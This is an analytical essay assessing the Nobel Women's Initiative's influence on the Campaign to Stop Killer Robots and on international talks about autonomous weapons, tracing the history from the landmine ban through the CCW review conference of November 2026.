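# The Nobel Women's Initiative and the autonomous weapons debate: an assessment of its influence

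## The organisation, the campaign and the Geneva talks

The Nobel Women's Initiative is an advocacy organisation in Ottawa, Canada. Six women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize founded it in 2006, mainly to support women's movements for peace and equality. In October 2012 it joined six other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in forming the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons before any army used them. The Initiative sat on the coalition's steering committee until December 2020. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN arms treaty, but have not agreed on a ban.

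The laureates' influence on governments is hard to judge, partly because accounts of the campaign tend to merge three actors. Jody Williams, an American laureate, was one of the campaign's principal spokespeople. The Nobel Women's Initiative, which she helped to found, was one member of the campaign. The campaign itself is a much larger coalition.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. No human decides to attack a particular target at a particular moment.

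The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, clearly qualifies as an autonomous weapon. It is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source. The operator chooses the area but not which radar the Harpy attacks. In an interview with Collective 20, a group of political writers, around 2020, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign in its first years, named the Harpy as one of the weapons the campaign opposed.

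A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person looking at a screen decides to fire. *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a profile on the Nobel Women's Initiative's website, makes the same distinction.

Phalanx is a harder case. It is a gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, and in automatic mode it fires without anyone approving each shot, so on a literal reading it meets the definition. But the British government said in a 2013 statement, quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the launch, that "a human operator oversees the entire engagement". Wareham told Collective 20 that the campaign was not targeting Phalanx, so its definition was wider than its list of targets. The campaign's test for such cases is "meaningful human control", the requirement that a person understand and decide on the use of force in more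 than a nominal way. A treaty's drafters would have to settle whether an operator with a few seconds to intervene has that control.

### What the Nobel Women's Initiative is for

Williams started it. As Hanel (2016) tells the story, she approached the other women who had won the peace prize and persuaded them to pool the profile and contacts that came with it. Her co-founders were Shirin Ebadi of Iran, Wangari Maathai of Kenya, Rigoberta Menchú Tum of Guatemala, and Mairead Maguire and Betty Williams of Northern Ireland. ("Williams" on its own always means Jody Williams here.)

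Most of the Nobel Women's Initiative's work has little to do with weapons. *Women for peace delegation 2008* lists among the organisation's highlights a three-week tour, led by Williams and Maathai in 2008, that included refugee camps on the Chad–Sudan and Thai–Burmese borders. Later delegations went to Central America, Ukraine and South Korea, and the Initiative also trains and mentors younger activists. Its *Strategic Directions 2023-2027* names three intended outcomes: a bolder women's movement, decision-makers who take up women activists' priorities, and more press coverage of those activists. That plan postdates the Initiative's years in the campaign, but the organisation described itself in much the same way at the campaign's launch in 2013. Disarmament fits its objection to militarism, but was one concern among several, and the one closest to Williams's own career.

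The plan also suggests that laureates have influence because the prize attracts press attention, which they can direct to other people's messages. It recounts a trip to Guatemala on which national reporters, often from media that ignored or maligned local women's movements for the rest of the year, followed the laureates around. The laureates then handed the activists what the plan calls "the Nobel mic". A disarmament coalition could use press attention in the same way.

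### How the Mine Ban Treaty came about

Williams won her prize for her work on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which later served as the model for the robot campaign. From 1992 she coordinated this coalition of NGOs, which wanted an outright ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments first took up the problem in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. Its review conference ended in May 1996 with a protocol that restricted mines but fell well short of banning them. More than 40 states already favoured a ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), an account by two members of the Red Cross delegation to the later negotiations. But the CCW's rules required every state to agree.

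Canada then invited the pro-ban states to a conference in Ottawa that October. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated, a request he made without warning the other delegations. Many people thought the CCW protocol was the strictest agreement possible. Only about 50 governments publicly supported a comprehensive ban at that point, but 121 signed the treaty fourteen months later.

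The procedure explains much of this. Austria circulated a draft within weeks, and a core group of governments from several regions steered it through meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. At Brussels, in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration endorsing a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo in September, and the others could only observe. A government therefore had to accept the goal before it could negotiate the wording. If delegates could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority would decide, though Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) notes that they never had to use this rule. The United States asked for an exception to cover Korea, but the conference refused, and the United States had no veto.

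Campaigners attended the talks throughout and had observer status at Oslo, where they won provisions on help for mine victims and lobbied against the American amendments. One US negotiator complained that NGOs had "virtually equal status inside the delegations". The drawback of this route was that some of the most important military powers stayed out. China, Russia and the United States were among 33 states that had still not joined by 2022.

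The Nobel Committee credited Williams and the landmine campaign with turning a ban "from a vision to a feasible reality". Maslen and Herby also credit the political will of governments, the skill of the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. She had campaigned against mines and died the day before the Oslo conference opened. It is difficult to say how much of the result the campaigners produced, even in the case that won the prize.

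### Why the landmine campaigners started again

Autonomous weapons looked like a poor candidate for a similar campaign. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of how disarmament campaigns choose their subjects, lists the obstacles. There were no victims, because nobody had fully developed the weapons, and the technology was too complicated to sum up in a slogan. No government had offered to lead, as Canada had on the landmine ban, and some respected humanitarians thought robots might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had been calling for international rules since 2007, and in 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with three other academics. But the big humanitarian organisations at first dismissed the subject as science fiction.

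In April 2011 Williams published an article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics* calling for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, no established disarmament NGO had the issue formally on its agenda that spring. Article 36, a small British group whose founders had worked on the campaign against cluster bombs, called for a ban in March 2012. Human Rights Watch followed in November with a report, *Losing Humanity*. Steve Goose, head of the organisation's arms division, edited the report, and Williams commented on it extensively.

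Explaining the decision, Wareham told Collective 20 that autonomous weapons had been on her division's list for years but it had lacked the time and money to work on them, and that by 2011 her colleagues were watching developments "with growing horror". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give a less emotional explanation. The cluster munitions campaign was winding down, which freed experienced people to look for a new subject, and NGOs competed to claim one first. A humanitarian ban also suited the landmine veterans' skills much better than a technical argument about degrees of autonomy would have. The people involved had close personal ties. Wareham had been Williams's assistant on the landmine campaign, and Goose had chaired that campaign and is married to Williams.

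Both explanations attribute the timing to people being available. They differ about motive, on which the network evidence is weaker. It shows that the same people ran one campaign after another, which would be expected whether they were careerists or believed in the method.

The campaigners saw the absence of casualties as a reason to act. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, another landmine group, said at the launch that the lesson of landmines was not to wait for a global crisis. Governments had also set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons pre-emptively.

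### The campaign at its launch

Representatives of seven NGOs met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign lists them as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament organisation. Two more NGOs, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, had joined by the public launch in London on 23 April 2013.

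The campaign demanded a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, adopted before they were in use. The ban would cover development, production and use, through an international treaty and national laws. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) argues that machines would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh whether an attack was proportionate, and that it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer was responsible for an unlawful killing. The paper also argues that one country's deployment could push others into an arms race, and that leaders who risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily. Williams, speaking for the Initiative, said that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line". The coalition, now called Stop Killer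 Robots and made up of more than 300 organisations, has since changed its goal to a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" these weapons.

A steering committee of member NGOs governs the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's *Terms of Reference* (2018) give the committee the power to set strategy, approve the budget, admit new members and clear anything published in the campaign's name. It decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by simple majority, so no single member has a veto. Members are not paid for serving. The coordinator, Wareham, handled day-to-day work and was employed by Human Rights Watch.

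By October 2018 the steering committee had grown to eleven organisations, including the Initiative, whose principal representative was Williams. She sat as its delegate because the coalition admitted only NGOs as members and referred individual experts to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. This makes the Initiative's influence harder to judge. When Williams spoke in that role she spoke for herself, the Initiative and the coalition at once, and an outside observer could not easily have told which of the three a government was listening to.

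### How Geneva and New York decide

The campaign took its demand to the CCW, the forum that the landmine campaigners had given up on. In 2013 the CCW's states parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years, and since 2017 a formal working body, the Group of Governmental Experts, has continued the talks. Wareham believed the United States had put the subject in the CCW "because they thought they could control it".

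The CCW works by consensus. A UN legal opinion of 2005 defined that as the absence of objection, so a state that keeps quiet lets a proposal through and a state that objects stops it. A new treaty on autonomous weapons would have to survive this rule several times over:

1. The states parties open a meeting by confirming its agenda and rules of procedure.
2. They agree on a mandate, which fixes what the Group of Governmental Experts may work on and for how long.
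3. The Group discusses the subject and adopts a report with any recommendations.
4. The states parties, at an annual meeting or a review conference, decide whether to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it.
5. The negotiators adopt a text, and each government then decides whether to join.

A single objection can block progress at any stage up to the adoption of the text, and Russia has objected as early as the adoption of the agenda. In March 2022 it refused to adopt the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, so the Group lost two of its five days and met informally for the other three. In November 2024 Russia held up the rules of procedure over the participation of observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society*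 (2024). Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes another dispute over observers' rights in November 2026.

Objections at the second and fourth steps do more lasting damage. At the review conference of December 2021 most states wanted a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference settled for a mandate to "consider proposals". This account comes from Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign until that year and argues for leaving the CCW, so it judges the forum as an advocate. Even so, it is fairly clear how the objections weakened the outcome. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the conference of November 2026 also ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, although many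 of the convention's 128 states parties had asked for one.

Unlike the Geneva talks, the UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority vote, and every UN member has a vote, so no single country can block a resolution. But its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. In December 1996 the Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to "pursue vigorously" a treaty against landmines. That resolution did not oblige any government to act, and the binding treaty was negotiated in Oslo.

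The Assembly can call a conference to write a treaty. In 2016, 123 states voted to hold one on prohibiting nuclear weapons. The conference met the following year under a two-thirds rule and adopted a treaty with one vote against and one abstention. Under the CCW's practice of consensus, the single opponent could have blocked it. The nuclear-armed states did not attend, and the treaty does not bind them. A majority in the Assembly could start negotiations on autonomous weapons in the same way, even if Russia or the United States objected, but it could not make either of them join the treaty.

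## The laureates' part in the campaign, 2012 to 2026

Only governments vote in Geneva and New York, so a Nobel laureate can affect the outcome only by persuading their leaders. Williams acknowledged this in *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a 2015 Democracy Now! interview, saying that campaigners could protest for as long as they liked, but nothing would happen "if the governments don't write the treaty."

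The prize is supposed to attract reporters, as it did on the Guatemala trip, so that a laureate's argument reaches voters and officials who might otherwise never have come across it. It is also supposed to get her meetings with officials, to which she can bring less famous people. The Nobel Women's Initiative plans its delegations so that laureates and local activists meet heads of state and cabinet ministers together. The organisation's *Highlights of our Work in 2023* gives an example from the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of world leaders and policymakers that rarely admits campaigners. Leymah Gbowee, a Liberian laureate, was invited to speak there, and through her the organisation got ten young activists into the conference.

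Most of the evidence of what the laureates did about autonomous weapons comes from interviews, speeches and joint statements, because private meetings seldom leave a public record.

### The first interviews

In November 2012, the week Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the American news programme Democracy Now! interviewed Williams and Steve Goose together. Williams said that she and her colleagues envisioned "a very similar campaign" to the one against landmines. Truthout's *Killer Robots* is a transcript of the interview.

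During the interview the host played a clip of Tom Standage, an editor at *The Economist*, who argued that armies could program robot soldiers not to rape or burn villages, and that robots would never act out of anger. Williams replied that robots would also lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing. She added that a country whose soldiers faced no danger would go to war more easily. The prize gave her standing to talk about treaties and the harm that weapons do, but not about robotics, and she deferred to the roboticist Noel Sharkey on whether a machine could make such judgements at all.

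Jody Williams's effect on the coverage is hard to separate from that of Human Rights Watch. The stories that week were about the organisation's report, and reporters knew it well enough that it could have got interviews without her. She probably made the story easier to tell, because she had already helped to ban landmines and was now proposing a ban on autonomous weapons.

Williams spoke again, for the Initiative, at the London launch in April 2013. In the 2015 interview she recalled the campaigners taking a "friendly killer robot" to Parliament, and said that within nine months they had forced governments to start discussing the weapons in Geneva. The nine-month figure is wrong. On 15 November 2013, not quite seven months after the launch, governments agreed to hold talks, which opened almost thirteen months after the launch.

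### The statement of 12 May 2014

The laureates made their largest joint contribution on 12 May 2014, the day before those talks began. Twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners (14 people and six organisations) issued a statement supporting a pre-emptive ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' press release *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014).

Six of the people belonged to the Nobel Women's Initiative: Williams, Gbowee, Shirin Ebadi, Mairead Maguire, Rigoberta Menchú Tum and Tawakkol Karman of Yemen. Four were former presidents: Lech Wałęsa of Poland, Óscar Arias Sánchez of Costa Rica, F.W. de Klerk of South Africa and José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste. The others were Archbishop Desmond Tutu, the Northern Irish politician John Hume, the Argentine activist Adolfo Pérez Esquivel and the Bangladeshi banker Muhammad Yunus. The organisations were Amnesty International,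 the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the International Peace Bureau, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and Pugwash.

Press reports differ on the number of laureates. A month later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) put it at "more than 20" and included Betty Williams, who is not on the original list.

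The Irish peace group Afri has the full text on its website, under the title *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*. The signatories called it "unconscionable" to develop machines that could kill without human intervention, and cited predictions that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away, or less. They first set out the case for the weapons: robots do not tire or panic, they keep soldiers out of danger, and they may cost less than crewed weapons. They then made the campaign's usual arguments about the laws of war, accountability and the ease of starting wars, and warned that robots would lack compassion and that civilians might suffer more of the harm from war. They also wanted a public debate, because until then the discussion had been almost entirely among scientists, ethicists, lawyers and soldiers.

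The signatories made no new arguments, and they themselves credited the legal ones to *Losing Humanity* and to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings. They did not address any government by name or suggest terms for a treaty. They contributed their names, some of which were better evidence of wider support than others. At least eight of the 20 already had close ties to the campaign: the six members of the Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash, which had co-founded the coalition, and the landmine campaign that Williams used to run. The four former presidents, who had no such ties, were probably more persuasive to diplomats.

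The campaign used the statement as part of a larger effort. On the same day Human Rights Watch issued a 26-page report on killer robots and human rights law, and the campaign sent 40 experts from 12 countries to the talks. In its press release, the campaign quoted Williams, "of the Nobel Women's Initiative", first and referred reporters to the Initiative's website for the statement, so the Initiative may well have collected the signatures. But the five press contacts at the end of the release all worked for other members of the coalition.

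Williams also delivered the statement in her own remarks to the meeting. Delegates therefore heard the endorsement directly, without any help from the press.

Williams's most distinctive contribution that spring was her criticism of the lack of women among the speakers. The organisers had invited 18 experts to address the delegates, all of them men. In an article for *Foreign Policy* that June, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted, Williams wrote that officials had privately told men in the campaign that "there were no suitable women to fill the slots". Only Norway officially objected. Article 36 started a list of men in the field who promised not to sit on all-male panels, and more than three dozen signed within days. The issue was much closer to the Nobel Women's Initiative's usual work than weapons law was, but the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which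 also sat on the steering committee, shared that interest. Williams's article mentions neither organisation.

### Williams's name and the organisation's

Williams kept giving interviews after 2014. In one with the Indian news site Firstpost, apparently from 2016, she cited a letter in which 3,100 people working in artificial intelligence called for a ban. As with Sharkey in 2012, she was using her fame to draw attention to other people's expertise.

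Attention increased again in 2019. In March she and other activists told reporters in Berlin that fully autonomous weapons could be in use within three to four years, much sooner than the 2014 statement had forecast. They urged Germany to lead an international campaign for a ban. "You cannot lead from the rear," Reuters quoted her as saying. *The Guardian* profiled her in April, and in October she spoke at a press conference at the UN.

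Some of this coverage named the Nobel Women's Initiative. The host of Democracy Now! introduced Williams as its chair in both 2012 and 2015. Reuters instead began its Berlin report with "Nobel Peace Prize laureate Jody Williams" and explained that she had won for her work against landmines. These few examples don't show how often the press named the organisation. The difference is understandable, because a host has time in a long interview to mention a guest's affiliations, while a news agency wants one credential that every reader will recognise.

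The Nobel Women's Initiative published a profile of a technology worker who had left her job over autonomous weapons. In the profile's suggestions for further reading, it called the campaign "endorsed by Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams", although the organisation had helped to found the campaign. Human Rights Watch, writing after the UN General Assembly of September 2019, credited "Nobel Peace laureates" with the warning that these weapons would cross "a moral and ethical Rubicon", but the phrase was Williams's own.

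There is little other record of the organisation's own work on autonomous weapons. The Nobel Women's Initiative's *Annual & Thematic Reports* lists 13 thematic reports, on subjects such as sexual violence in war, refugees and oil extraction, but none has a title about autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) briefly describes the eleven organisations then on the committee. Ten of the descriptions mention weapons, disarmament or armed violence. The exception is the Nobel Women's Initiative's, which is about making women's work for peace, justice and equality more visible. The organisation's place on the committee seems to have depended heavily on Williams.

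### Leaving the steering committee

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* states in its section on governance that the Nobel Women's Initiative "stepped down from the board in December 2020". The board is the campaign's steering committee, and the organisation held its seat until 31 December. Wikipedia's list of committee members is out of date and still includes the organisation.

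Neither the campaign nor the Nobel Women's Initiative has published a reason, but the Initiative was in serious trouble at the time. In July 2020 five employees and two consultants resigned together, saying that its leaders had failed to deal with their concerns and had tried to "devalue and diminish our voices". The five laureates who then made up the board expressed regret and ordered an external review (Oppenheim, 2020, *Nobel Women's Initiative leaders 'profoundly shaken' as seven staff step down*). In August, 34 former employees, consultants and interns signed a letter supporting those who had resigned.

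The reviewers found a "toxic, top-down, patriarchal culture", insecure jobs and pay, and emotional and "racially-charged" harm to staff. The Nobel Women's Initiative apologised, and the laureates handed its decision-making to an interim board.

After the resignations, the organisation also left Korea Peace Now!, a women's campaign to end the Korean War in which it had been one of four main members. According to Korea Peace Now!'s *Statement on Nobel Women's Initiative*, it withdrew because of the review and "the need to devote fully to their internal process". The same need is the most likely explanation for its departure from the robot campaign. It had just lost seven people and would have had to drop something, and autonomous weapons were never central to its work. This is an inference from timing and from one parallel case.

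The campaign was also reorganising. It adopted a new vision statement in November 2020, and in March 2021 Human Rights Watch gave up the coordinator's job, which passed to Article 36. The Nobel Women's Initiative and Human Rights Watch, both founders of the campaign, thus became less prominent within four months of each other. Human Rights Watch withdrew less, since it still held its committee seat in October 2026.

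The campaign now wanted "one voice, many faces", with its own staff representing it in public. In September 2020 it had hired a government relations manager in Geneva to deal with diplomats. The manager's job included gaining access to officials, which was one of the main things a laureate could offer.

### What the laureates have worked on since

Williams herself continued to speak about autonomous weapons. In a 2021 interview reported by Common Dreams, she named killer robots and the modernisation of nuclear weapons as the biggest threats to peace. In April 2024 she was among 38 speakers at a forum the campaign held in Vienna, alongside Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director for disarmament. In July 2026 she and Kmentt spoke on a panel called "Moral Challenges of AI and War" at a gathering of Nobel laureates at the Vatican, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel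 Laureates Assembly*. The meeting dealt mainly with nuclear weapons, and The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) reproduces its declaration on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons.

Her organisation has done much less. Its strategy for 2023 to 2027 does not mention autonomous weapons, and includes disarmament only in a list of causes alongside climate change. This is partly because the organisation is small. It had five staff when it wrote the strategy and hoped to have ten by 2027. Its *Highlights of our Work in 2025* covers a delegation to the West Bank and Jordan and advocacy on Ukraine, Iran, Sudan, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but not autonomous weapons. Its *Letter from the laureates*, which looks back on the same year, does not mention them either. None of the eleven statements it issued between 22 April and 21 October 2026 has a title about autonomous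 weapons.

The laureates renewed their call for a ban in the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Statement* (2025), which the organisation posted on 17 September. One of its 18 recommendations to governments and international organisations reads, in full, "Ban lethal autonomous weapons and advance nuclear disarmament." The laureates gave more space to disinformation, on which they asked for a binding UN treaty. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the prize in 2021, has made fighting disinformation her cause. She is the member laureate most closely associated with technology, and she gave an interview about regulating AI in September 2026, but her main concern in the joint statement is what technology companies publish and promote.

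When the organisation does address weapons, the subject is more often landmines than autonomous weapons. Its website lists more than 50 items of press coverage from October 2022 to December 2025. Three of the headlines are about mines, and only one is recognisably about autonomous weapons. It comes from a German newsletter in February 2024 and reads "Einer Maschine kann man sich nicht ergeben", or "You cannot surrender to a machine". In 2025 several countries were planning to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which had served as the model for a ban on killer robots, and that June the organisation published a statement by Nobel laureates defending the ban on mines.

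### The coalition's growth

The Nobel Women's Initiative was one of the seven organisations that formed the campaign. By the time it left the steering committee, the coalition had 171 members, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Adapting in the 2020 pandemic* (2020).

| Date | Member organisations | Nobel Women's Initiative on the steering committee? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 7 | Yes |
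| May 2014 | 51 | Yes |
| October 2018 | 86 | Yes |
| October 2019 | 130 | Yes |
| December 2020 | 171 | Until 31 December |
| March 2021 | 174 | No |
| March 2025 | 274 | No |
| October 2026 | More than 300 | No |

Recruitment to the coalition did not closely follow the laureates' activity. The coalition gained about eight members a year in the four and a half years after their 2014 statement, about 39 a year between October 2018 and December 2020, and about 25 a year in the four years after March 2021.

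The small grants that the campaign began giving its members in 2018 may explain more of this growth, because they gave organisations a reason to join. The campaign distributed $425,100 in the year to March 2021, and $232,280 in two rounds between June 2024 and March 2025, when recruitment was slower. Most of its income in 2020–21 came from an anonymous group of private donors in Geneva. Williams's publicity in 2019 may have helped too, but the faster growth had begun by then or soon after, and it continued through 2020.

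As of October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists twelve organisations on the campaign's steering committee, including newer members such as Privacy International and Norwegian People's Aid. Four of the nine groups that led the campaign at its launch are no longer on the committee: the Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and the Association for Aid and Relief Japan. The Initiative's departure looks less unusual given that three other original groups also left.

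The campaign still seeks prominent supporters, but it now finds them among scientists, faith groups and politicians. By March 2021 one of its members had gathered signatures from 170 Dutch scientists, and 33 faith groups had endorsed a statement that other members had launched. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 132 members of parliament who had pledged support. It also devotes a paragraph to Geoffrey Hinton, an early supporter from within AI research who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The report mentions Williams once, in its list of speakers at Vienna.

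## What governments did, and how much of it the laureates can be credited with

Governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013. Thirteen years later they had a shared text to work from but still had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

### Talks and votes up to October 2026

Governments first committed only to a four-day informal meeting, which the CCW's states parties agreed to on 15 November 2013 and held from 13 to 16 May 2014. Five states called for a ban there: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. More informal meetings followed. According to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. The group first met in November 2017.

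By August 2020, when Human Rights Watch published a survey of 97 countries' positions, 30 wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Few of the 30 were able to build them. China was, but it wanted to ban only their use.

After the review conference of December 2021 failed to agree on negotiations, supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly. In 2023 Austria introduced a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and 152 states voted for it that December. A second resolution won 166 votes in December 2024, and a third won 164 in December 2025. The United States voted for the first two and, after a change of president, against the third.

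Meanwhile, the expert group in Geneva was drafting "a set of elements of an instrument", as the states parties had asked it to do in 2023. They had left open whether the instrument would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the draft. A year later 76 states had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Automated Decision Research is the campaign's own monitoring project, but it lists the statements it counts.

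The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a later meeting. The agreed elements require a responsible human chain of command and limits on targets, duration and area. They rule out transferring responsibility to a machine but do not ban any type of weapon.

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

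The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have at some point backed a legally binding instrument, some of them outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at the Geneva conference three weeks after the vote (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

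### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The expert group's mandate was about to run out, and the conference had to decide what would replace it.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, which was to negotiate a new protocol to the convention within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, offered a slower version as incoming chair of one of the conference's main committees. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the proposals are public documents.

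The United States wanted a voluntary document and five years to write it. Russia also preferred guidelines to a protocol, and open-ended discussions to negotiations.

| Proposal | Intended product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
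| Adopted by the conference | Document whose legal status is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and some formal meetings had to be cancelled. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats argued over a few words through the last night and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

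The fullest account of the text they adopted is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 based on the conference's final document. The expert group is to write an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, then report to the states parties and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol.

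The conference did not produce a treaty, or a mandate to negotiate one, because the decision avoids the word "negotiate" and does not commit anyone to a binding result. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord.

The new mandate is still stronger than the one it replaced, because the group must now draft an instrument instead of collecting elements for one. If every government accepted the draft, the states parties could adopt it as a protocol in 2028 or soon after, and the drafting would in effect have been a negotiation. But the group must adopt its report by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a protocol, just as they blocked a mandate to negotiate one.

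Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced by Ziegler. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) gave the most exact description of the three, regretting that governments had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

### Whether the dates fit

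The laureates published their joint statement six months after the CCW agreed to hold talks, so it cannot be the reason the talks began. Williams and the Nobel Women's Initiative had been campaigning for about a year by November 2013 and could have contributed to that decision in other ways, but so could every other founding member of the coalition.

The timing of the big votes in the General Assembly matches the laureates' activity even less closely. The first came in 2023, almost three years after the Initiative left the steering committee. An early push can take years to have an effect, and governments might never have held those votes if nobody had raised the subject in 2012. But everyone who was active at the start could claim credit on those grounds.

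The case for the laureates' influence is strongest between May 2014 and August 2020, when the number of states calling for a ban rose from five to 30. If their signatures had moved governments, the effect should have been easiest to see in their own countries, where they were best known. The 14 signatories came from twelve countries, and by 2020 only three of those, Argentina, Costa Rica and Guatemala, were among the 30. All three are in Latin America, which accounted for half of the list, including many states without a signatory. Poland, South Africa and Timor-Leste, whose former presidents had signed, were not on it. This check is crude, since a former president may have little sway with a successor's government, but it shows no sign of an effect.

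The goal has also changed since the laureates called for a pre-emptive ban on all autonomous weapons. Most proposals now follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross, for example, wants to prohibit weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and weapons that target people, and to restrict the others. Even if the talks in Geneva succeed, a treaty on these lines would allow some weapons that the laureates wanted to ban.

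### Whether governments cite the laureates

If a government named the laureates as a reason for its position, that would be much better evidence of their influence than a sequence of dates. In the debates of 2025 and 2026, governments mostly gave other reasons. Brazil's 42-state statement relied on the progress of the expert group's text, and the seven countries built their proposal on the same text. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the Red Cross, said that states were preparing draft mandates in response to a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross's president. Lennane was crediting his own employer, but he named a specific appeal and the response to it.

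The lack of a citation is weak evidence that the laureates had no influence. Diplomats justify their positions with law and national interest, and would rarely say publicly that a laureate had changed their minds. A private conversation between Williams and a foreign minister could have influenced a government's position without being mentioned in a speech.

The campaign's influence is easier to trace in the words governments use. In September 2026 Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for rules "that preserve meaningful human control". Article 36, a founding member of the campaign, introduced that phrase into the debate in 2013. The phrase is distinctive enough that its spread among governments is good evidence that they were listening to the campaign.

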